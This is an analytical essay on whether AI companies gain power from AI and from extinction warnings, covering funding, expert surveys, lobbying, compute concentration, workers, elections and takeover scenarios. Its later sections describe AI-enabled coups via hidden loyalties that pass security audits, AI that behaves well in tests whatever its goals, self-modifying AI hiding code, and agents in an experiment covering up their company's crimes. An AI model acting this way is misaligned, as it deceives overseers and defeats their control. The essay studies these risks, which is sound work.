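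The critics' examples mostly show that AI safety research has gained money, which could happen without ethics research losing any. O'Sullivan points to significant sums put into AI safety by philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He thinks young researchers follow the money and prestige. The Contrarian mentions the many millions that Silicon Valley has given to think tanks such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's. But a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness and never considered funding audits of hiring software. To show that safety research took money from ethics research, someone would need to find funders who switched from ethics to safety, or universities that closed an ethics programme to open a safety one.

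Both fields also compete with the much larger field of AI research and development, where annual spending was heading for $250 billion in 2025, by El Louadi's figures. Roytburg and Miller note that both communities complain of too little investment, and that markets reward capability over restraint. The DAIR Institute statement includes a related complaint about academics who depend on Silicon Valley for funds. That dependence could discourage research on corporate power even if nobody worried about rogue AI.

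### Have the experts forgotten about power?

Specialists advise governments and teach students, so their priorities matter to both of the claims tested so far. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that institutions carry on as now, and then assuming that institutions take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

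| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 points, from about 17% to 9%. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

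The one-point gap between power centralisation (18%) and misalignment (17%) is too small to support the priority version of the corporate-power argument. The interval around the estimate for power centralisation is nearly 13 points wide and overlaps heavily with the intervals for the other risks in the table. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own field, with between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. Different, partly overlapping groups therefore produced the two figures, and each group may have been unusually worried about its own subject.

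The definition of catastrophe is also very loose. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as permanent authoritarian rule. Experts who expected a costly market crash could therefore have given the same answer as experts who expected mass death. Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. "Power centralisation" is broad too, because it includes governments and any other group that gains from owning powerful AI, as well as the unfair distribution of benefits.

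The study does count against the idea that fear of dangerous AI has pushed concern about power off the experts' agenda. On average, the panel rated the two concerns similarly, though an average cannot show whether the same people worried about both or whether ethics and safety specialists each voted for their own concern. The panel also showed little sign of blaming AI itself instead of the people behind it. For nearly all of the 24 risks, it rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them, and it gave governments and regulators similar ratings. The public may be more likely than experts to overlook who built a system.

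### Do companies gain influence over the rules?

AI companies have access to legislators. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) reports that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other firms spent weeks that spring asking legislators for limited regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate panel and two weeks later signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told the magazine that a "ghost story" was diverting attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve.

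Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, noticed a similar sequence in September 2026. Within days of Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for new government rules, and within a day his rivals Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Kinzinger does not claim that anyone staged this. The news media's choice of experts can also give the industry influence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Bender says interviewers defer to people from the industry, whether they predict paradise or doom, and treat outside critics as a token sceptical voice.

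Writers on the right explain what AI companies might hope to gain from worry about rogue AI. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* draws on the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often benefits the firms it regulates. A large company can afford fixed compliance costs that a new rival may not be able to. Philip Morris, which had half of the American cigarette market, lobbied for a tobacco law that banned free samples, billboards and branded merchandise, which a newcomer might have used to win customers.

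Whether Stigler's theory fits AI depends on how the rules are written, and O'Sullivan's own example fits it poorly. He complains that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Those duties fell on the biggest companies and spared small firms unless they tried to catch up. In this case, fear of future machines drew the government's attention to the companies. O'Sullivan still has a point, because the order's demands on model safety were firmer than anything it did about wages, surveillance or competition, and a company can be closely supervised for what its models might do but very little for how it treats its workers.

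The panic of 2026 is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* says that widespread alarm led to little legislation because lawmakers were afraid of falling behind China. Companies may be happy with no rules, but in that case they were protected by fear of China rather than fear of rogue AI. Some critics also treat every outcome as good for the companies. They claim that warnings of doom attract investors, and that the slowdown the warnings call for would give companies time to raise profits before selling shares. Kinzinger does acknowledge that the warnings can hurt the companies, tracing much of the public backlash against data centres to the industry's own frightening predictions.

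Of the three claims, only the one about influence over the rules has much support, and it needs narrowing. The experiments found no consistent loss of concern about present harms, and nobody has shown that research money has moved from ethics to safety. Companies do have unusual influence over which AI dangers officials discuss and whose expertise counts, and talking about extinction is one way they exercise it. But companies can have such influence without warning of catastrophe, as cigarette companies did when they shaped their own regulation. Judging how far AI companies' influence extends into law requires looking at particular bills, such as California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, where companies had to say what they wanted changed.

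## How does AI add to the power of the companies that own it?

AI might give its owners other kinds of power besides influence over the rules. A company has power over a market when its customers and rivals have to accept its terms. It has power over a society when it can change people's laws, their working lives or the information they get, even if they have never bought anything from it. The owner of the only petrol station on an island, for example, has plenty of power over the local fuel market but hardly any over the island's society.

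*Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that AI companies are gaining both, and that AI strengthens whoever deploys it even when it works badly. For example, when faulty software rejects a job applicant, the applicant often cannot find out why, let alone appeal.

Two books supply much of the theory behind this view. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because they lay claim to other people's writing and art, rely on badly paid workers abroad to label data, and dominate research into their own technology. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from more productive technology only if it makes employers want more workers and those workers have enough bargaining power to demand higher pay. On this view,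 a company that decides which tasks to automate also influences how the gains are divided.

### Chips, data centres and rivals

The largest AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier.

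The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although its data do not cover every owner. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned about 5%, less than any one of the biggest American owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell access to them.

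Brennan and colleagues explain how AI companies that rent computing power come to depend on the companies that supply it. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing power, and in return OpenAI committed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Microsoft's cloud services and share its future revenue. Under the terms they describe in 2025, Microsoft took 20% of that revenue. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both, so some of their money comes back to them as rent. New cloud companies don't necessarily reduce this dependence. CoreWeave, which is backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, relied heavily on sales to Microsoft, one of the companies it was trying to compete with.

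Data and distribution add to the advantage. Meta has a constant supply of photos and videos from Facebook and Instagram users, while a newcomer has to find its own data. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that for these companies "the house always wins". If computing power stays scarce, cloud companies profit from controlling the supply. If models become more efficient, the companies' costs fall and people use AI more. But the companies' financial results for the third quarter of 2026, which Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI") relays from the Financial Times, make this conclusion hard to accept.

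| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

After these results, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, so their investors evidently think they can lose from AI. *Artificial Power* also made the opposite mistake of underestimating the companies when it claimed in June 2025 that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon. Amazon's cloud revenue has since grown by 39% in a year, to $46 billion a quarter. Correcting that mistake strengthens the report's main argument, because a company with paying customers is more powerful than one that depends on a bubble.

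A better objection is that the companies that make AI models compete fiercely. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the gap between the best and the tenth-best model, in a popular ranking based on users' votes, had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. It also found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. Epoch AI roughly estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

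This competition protects people who buy access to models, but it does much less to weaken the companies that own the data centres. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude may be moving from Microsoft's computers to Amazon's. Cheaper models can even help companies that already have an audience. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival to OpenAI's best model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. So there is good evidence of market power in computing and distribution, but not in AI models. It is still unclear whether data-centre owners can charge enough to recover what they have spent.

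### Workers

Workers can bargain because their employer needs them, and an employer that could automate their jobs would need them less. In a 2026 discussion with Bernie Sanders and the congressman Ro Khanna, which Common Dreams reported, the writer Naomi Klein said of the technology billionaires, "They want to be free from their workers." In the same discussion, Khanna claimed that wages fell for 60 years during the Industrial Revolution even as Britain became wealthy. Acemoglu and Johnson use the same history, but say wages barely rose for decades and improved later, after workers had organised and technology had created new tasks for them.

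A company can also use AI to supervise the workers it keeps. "Algorithmic management" means software that assigns, tracks or rates people's work. Brennan and colleagues mention Hubstaff, which measures workers' time and productivity, and Appriss Secure, which predicts which employees will commit fraud. In an OECD survey, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, though many of these tools are fairly simple software.

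AI monitoring tools mostly give power to employers, few of whom build the most advanced AI. A warehouse firm that tracks its packers gains power over them whether it buys the software from Google or from a start-up. Brennan and colleagues reply that the big companies earn money either way, because many small suppliers run on their clouds. But that income doesn't by itself give the big companies control over the packers. The evidence on monitoring better supports the claim that AI strengthens employers in general than the claim that it strengthens the companies that own it.

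The evidence on lost jobs is weaker than Klein's "jobs apocalypse" suggests. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, but employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Chatbots were still new when these researchers collected their data, and Danish workers have unusually strong unions.

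The Danish study is less reassuring about workers' bargaining power. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but hardly any of that gain reached their pay. Acemoglu and Johnson would expect this where employers decide how to divide the benefits. Employers can also gain from automation without replacing anyone, because workers who think a machine could do their jobs may ask for less. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare pay settlements in occupations that AI threatens with those in similar occupations that it doesn't.

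In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to save money. The reason may have been the cost of data centres more than AI's ability to do the employees' work. Either way, the offer is not evidence that workers were sharing in the AI boom.

### Users

Unlike a search engine, which offers a list of links, a chatbot usually gives one answer, and its developer decides how it should behave. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer's choices affect a model's persuasiveness by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

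This study shows that a company could use a chatbot to change people's political views, not that any company is doing so. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most people don't do. The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so this power isn't exclusive to the biggest companies.

An incident in 2025 offers some direct evidence of how easily a developer can change what users read. In May, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That one edit reached a huge audience almost at once. But people noticed the change because it was clumsy, and they could switch to another chatbot. A slight bias shared by several chatbots would be harder to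 detect.

Users also gain a great deal. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion across all users for 2024, far more than AI companies earned from them. This is the best evidence that customers, rather than companies, capture most of the value.

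But the same answers can also measure dependence. Someone who would need $98 to go without a chatbot for a month might put up with a higher price, more advertising or less privacy. The company can't exploit this very far as long as it has close rivals. Google hasn't yet found a way to earn as much from advertising in its AI answers as from ordinary search links. If a chatbot held years of a person's work and private conversations, switching would be harder, and competition between models would offer less protection. Tuning products to keep people coming back would make this worse.

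### The state, and the campaign against Alex Bores

Governments buy AI as well as regulating it. Brennan and colleagues expect that a consultancy such as Deloitte, which already works with Google's cloud business, will find Google's AI the easiest to sell to its government clients. This prediction is plausible, but they have better evidence about data centres.

Companies often tell states that they will build elsewhere without tax breaks, and by 2025 at least 32 states offered subsidies. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7%. Brennan and colleagues calculate that the exemption would cost the state more than $1.7 billion for a single large data centre. Electricity companies also offer data centres contracts with special rates, and may recover the difference from other customers. Regulators often approve these contracts in uncontested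 hearings, and many of the details are confidential.

In January 2025 Virginia legislators from both parties proposed several bills to control data centres. The industry fought them, and a political committee connected to its lobby group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. Only one bill passed, which would have allowed, but not required, local authorities to assess some environmental effects, and the governor vetoed it. This influence over legislation is power over a society, because even people who never use AI may pay higher electricity bills as a result of data centres. States may also be offering larger tax incentives than they need to. The Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites told the New York Times that he couldn't recall a tax incentive ever determining where the company built.

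AI executives and investors also spend money more publicly, on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It began in August 2025 with most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) quotes its mission statement, which includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" and anyone who supports them. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

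The committee's network spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by about four points. In his concession speech, Bores said that some very powerful people had wanted "to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

There are good reasons to doubt that the money beat Bores. More AI money supported him than opposed him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the groups that favoured stricter safety rules. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, accounted for $13–15 million of that. Lasher was already the favourite and benefited from $10 million of Michael Bloomberg's money. Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and said he wouldn't be taking his cues from either company.

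Leading the Future may have cared less about that one seat than about scaring other politicians. If so, the November elections were discouraging for the group. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, so its success rate is weak evidence of its influence. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. A Republican senator it backed in South Carolina lost, though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points. Brockman cancelled a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected.

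Critics sometimes exaggerate how much AI money goes into elections. Sanders said in the discussion with Klein that AI had already put $400 million into the 2026 elections. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June, according to a count cited by Michigan Public. Common Dreams' *Before Citizens United, Corporations Spent $12.8 Million on 2010 Elections* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen counted $391 million at the end of October, but only by including cryptocurrency and online betting companies.

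Still, the roughly $54 million that Leading the Future spent equals about forty minutes of the four big companies' capital spending for the year. The industry could afford far more if it thought that money worked. Leading the Future also doesn't need a majority in Congress to block a law, because most federal laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Companies also lobby between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025. No federal AI law followed, but Congress was failing to pass laws on almost everything else too, so it is hard to know how much the lobbying contributed.

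Companies' own reports won't settle how AI adds to their power. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the concentration of power as a risk of AI. A company has little reason to describe its own strength as a danger. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, because neither was listed on a stock exchange.

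The evidence that AI gives companies power over markets is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it gives them power over society. The clearest cases of power over society are the tax breaks and electricity contracts, which companies won where few voters were paying attention. Companies may lose that power if such deals get much publicity. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

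## If AI obeys its owner, what danger remains?

AI companies get some power from tax breaks and campaign money, but society still needs people to do nearly all of its work. Some AI safety researchers think it could be catastrophic if AI became able to do most of that work, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

"Aligned with Whom?", a paper by Korinek and Balwit, uses the term "direct alignment" for an AI that always pursues its operator's goals. If researchers achieved this, the same technique would serve both a hospital that wants shorter waiting lists and a police chief who wants a list of everyone at a protest. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but the developers choose which ones.

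*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) summarises the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that if AI far exceeded human intelligence, reliable obedience would give near-absolute power to whoever controlled it. Friederich thinks this could lead to lasting totalitarianism or a military disaster. He wants liberal democracies to spend generations building an AI that is part of their democratic institutions and isn't subservient to its operators. The drawback is that an AI able to refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones, including an order to shut down.

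Grey and Segerie sort the causes of AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and only misalignment requires an AI to pursue the wrong goals. They include corporations among the possible misusers, and treat the concentration of power as a systemic effect, which no single actor intends. AI safety researchers started by asking which disasters humanity could never recover from. A permanent dictatorship is one, whether the dictator is a machine or a person with obedient machines. Critics of the companies started from low pay, surveillance and monopoly, which they oppose whether or not the harm is permanent. So the two groups can agree that AI concentrates power and still disagree about how much a reversible harm matters.

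### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who seizes a state needs many soldiers to leave their barracks and many officials to keep the ministries running, and a coup can be stopped if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check.

- A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
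- The head of an AI company could have hidden loyalties trained into its products. For example, military robots might pass all of an army's security tests and later carry out a coup on the executive's behalf.
- A few people in a company or government could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

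Staff already restrain AI companies to some extent, as OpenAI's employees did when they objected to its president's political donation. AI staff may be more compliant. The agents in the McGill experiment usually covered up crimes for their company, although nobody had trained them to be secretly loyal. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the most talented people are often hard to buy because they care about their own work. Copies of an AI researcher would work on whatever the company chose.

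Who would hold power after such a coup depends on how it happened. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI helps the people who already command them, so a state or its leader would hold power. Hidden loyalties help whoever trains the AI, currently usually a company. This scenario best fits the corporate-power argument, although a few executives would benefit rather than the shareholders, and they would then be running a state. Sole access could help either a company or a government.

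An obvious objection is that a government can send police to a data centre and arrest the people who run it, while a company has no comparable force. The objection is weaker if the AI has hidden loyalties, because the executive would be using the state's own weapons. But the army would first have to hand those weapons over to AI it couldn't properly inspect, and probably buy most of that AI from one supplier.

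Companies also have rivals, whose own AI could help expose or resist a plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a company whose AI did its research could pull far ahead of the others. Drago and Laine doubt this because they expect progress to depend partly on robots and on data that nobody can gather quickly by computer alone. The first company to use AI to improve AI therefore wouldn't automatically get an enormous lead. If they are right, a coup based on sole access to the most advanced AI is less likely, but hidden loyalties would remain a danger, since a company can be a major military supplier without being far ahead.

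A third objection is that executives still have to obey the law. They do, but only because police officers and officials enforce court rulings. The law would therefore protect people better in the first stages of a takeover than in the last. It is also unclear whether AI armies would make coups easier overall. Drago and Laine note that fewer people would have to go along with an order, but that software could also control who may give one. The first change would help a president who refused to leave office, while the second might stop a rebellious colonel.

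Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable AI with several independent parties. They want governments to supervise the companies more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Governments could start using multiple suppliers now. Audits will probably be harder, because a system with a hidden loyalty would be designed to pass them. If AI systems are to refuse illegal orders, as human staff can, someone outside the company has to check that its executives can't switch the refusal off.

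### Rulers who don't need their people

A government could also respect the constitution but lose interest in most of its citizens. Drago and Laine think that AI able to do nearly all jobs would have this effect, which they call the intelligence curse. They say states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the position of those in charge, for instance by voting. States build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology firms offer free meals and high salaries because skilled programmers can leave. If AI did the work, the first reason would disappear.

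The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can live off oil has little need to educate anybody. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it, whereas AI would keep improving and robots could eventually do the physical work. They don't think a preference for human teachers would protect teachers' jobs, because the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

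This hasn't happened. The Danish study of chatbots found hardly any effect on pay, and Drago and Laine are predicting the effects of much more capable systems. They say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75%. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, since a government might also raise taxes on AI companies to pay for better schools. It would be more worrying if the share of revenue from company taxes rose while spending on ordinary people fell.

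Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced, because an autocrat who has reason to fear a revolt may buy off the population with public services.

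Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring. A ruler who gives people services out of fear can take them away again, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might leave him with nothing to fear. This is a good reply about autocracies but a less convincing one about democracies, where the leading American AI companies are based. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine themselves cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the usual decline. They answer that few states are as well run as Norway and that global freedom has declined for 19 years in a row. But that makes the curse a danger to weak democracies rather than inevitable for all of them.

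It is also unclear whether companies would be the ones to benefit. Drago and Laine say AI companies would become "the new rentiers", collecting a fee from nearly every other business, while landowners and energy companies would grow richer too. They expect states to live off taxes on all of them. But in the oil business, the state has often ended up as the owner. The Saudi, Venezuelan and Norwegian governments all own most of their country's main oil company. If AI followed oil, a government with an army would have a strong reason to take over its most valuable company, or at least to tax it very heavily. Unless companies can prevent this, perhaps by capturing the government or moving to another country, the intelligence curse describes the danger of a state that no longer needs its people rather than of corporate power.

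Drago and Laine propose a three-part remedy. First, they want better defences against AI disasters, because fear of such disasters is a common reason for putting AI under central control. Second, they want companies to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them and, later, AI that is aligned with individual users. Third, they want to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change. Aligning AI with its users directly answers the question "aligned to whom?", but it would do little for someone whose personal AI had to compete with a company running a million better ones.

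### Nobody in charge

Both of these scenarios have winners, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might have none. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Farmers, drivers and baristas, who mostly want to earn a living, supply a customer with coffee because she has money, and she has money because she does useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

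AI could weaken both halves of this arrangement without anyone planning it. Firms let AI make more decisions because it is faster and cheaper, and firms that insist on careful human supervision lose business to those that don't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. As less money goes to workers, what workers want matters less to businesses. People can still vote, but a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to them, and companies can spend their growing wealth on changing its policies.

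Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in two ways. In the milder version, people stay well off through government payments or shares in companies, but lose most of their influence over what the economy is for. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. In either case, every AI might be following its instructions, because each manager would tell it to keep up with the competition. That is why they say it is "not sufficient" to make individual systems obey their designers.

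Drago and Laine imagine a company that replaces its junior staff with AI first and then works its way up, until the board decides that the best AI would do a better job than the chief executive. They call this the most speculative part of their account. If it happened, the company would still own property and make profits, but people would make hardly any of its decisions. Stross, who regards companies as slow AIs, might call that the purest form of corporate power. The company would become more powerful while its owners had less say in what it did, which doesn't fit the usual argument that AI multiplies what its owner can do.

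Rivalry between companies makes a corporate coup harder but this kind of drift more likely. No firm can slow down alone, and neither can a state that competes with others. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat most attempts at resistance. But the recent city votes against data centres show that people can notice a change and act on it while they still have influence. Local votes won't be enough, because a company can build elsewhere, but nothing prevents national governments from acting too.

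The law could also require human decisions in particular places, such as courts or hospitals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating every decision handed to AI as a step towards disaster, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules under which it works. The paper calls disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost its influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way of getting it back. A city that lets software run its traffic lights is far from that point, though it would be closer if it had no engineers left who could run them any other way.

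Another weakness is the assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* identifies as common to accounts of gradual disempowerment. If AI stopped improving while businesses still needed people for, say, a third of their work, those people could still strike and would still have wages to spend. Many workers would be worse off, but humanity would not be powerless.

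Kulveit and colleagues offer less in the way of safeguards than the other researchers. They call for measures to protect human influence, ways to estimate how much of it people have already lost, and research on how large numbers of AI systems and institutions affect one another. They admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) links catastrophe more directly to the harms that AI ethics researchers study. She calls a risk decisive if it involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She includes misinformation, discrimination, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs among these disruptions.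 For example, a country might normally recover from an attack on its power grid within weeks, but it might not if many people were out of work, nobody believed official announcements and the emergency services' software had also failed.

Her distinction challenges a common way of dividing the two camps. She cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said Timnit Gebru's concerns differed from his and were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the exploitation and synthetic media that Gebru and her colleagues complained about in 2023 could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. A regulator who wanted to prevent extinction would then have a reason to enforce labour law.

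Companies would cause many of these disruptions, but a collapse would ruin them too. So accumulative risk supports the critics' demand that governments restrain companies now, but not the idea that companies will end up in control.

The hypothesis also holds only if harms build up faster than societies repair them. Courts, elections and new laws sometimes undo damage, as safety rules did for cars. Several harms at once may also prompt reform instead of collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could use past trends and regular monitoring to set thresholds for when social harms become critical. She leaves the thresholds themselves to other researchers, and without them it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that only has many problems.

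## What if the company cannot control its AI?

Robot soldiers can carry out a coup for an executive only if they obey him. Any other power that AI is supposed to give a company also depends on the AI following the company's instructions, so a company that cannot control its AI gains little power from it.

The main objection to the argument that the danger is corporate power and not rogue machines is that companies may be unable to control their AI. Anyone who predicts that companies will use extremely capable AI to dominate society assumes they can steer it. Many alignment researchers say nobody yet knows how to ensure that companies can steer systems much more capable than people.

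Critics of the companies can reply that a company could do serious harm with AI that is no harder to control than today's, since monitoring warehouse workers or winning a tax break for a data centre doesn't require superintelligence. But the more capable the AI they have in mind, the more they need to explain why it would keep following orders, which limits how much power they can say AI will give companies.

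### The objection from two directions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the strong form of the objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, but engineers can't tell from those numbers what the model will aim at in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence might stray just as far from what its training rewarded. It could kill people without hating them if it wanted the resources they live on and was better at getting them.

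In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if any company builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, including the company's shareholders. On this view, the owner's character hardly matters, and a charity that built one would be as dangerous as a monopolist.

Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can test a model, notice bad behaviour and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would be enough, since a clever system could behave well in tests whatever its goals were. That is possible, but it makes their claim very hard to check, because good behaviour would no longer count as evidence against it. Their argument is also about superintelligence, so it doesn't show how long a company could control a weaker system.

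The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from a podcast interview. Keeping a superintelligence safe forever would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and nobody has managed this even with simpler programs. An AI that can modify itself could also store parts of its code somewhere its makers never look. But a company doesn't need permanent control to do great damage. If control had a hypothetical 99% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century but a 90% chance of lasting ten years, which is plenty of time to take over a country.

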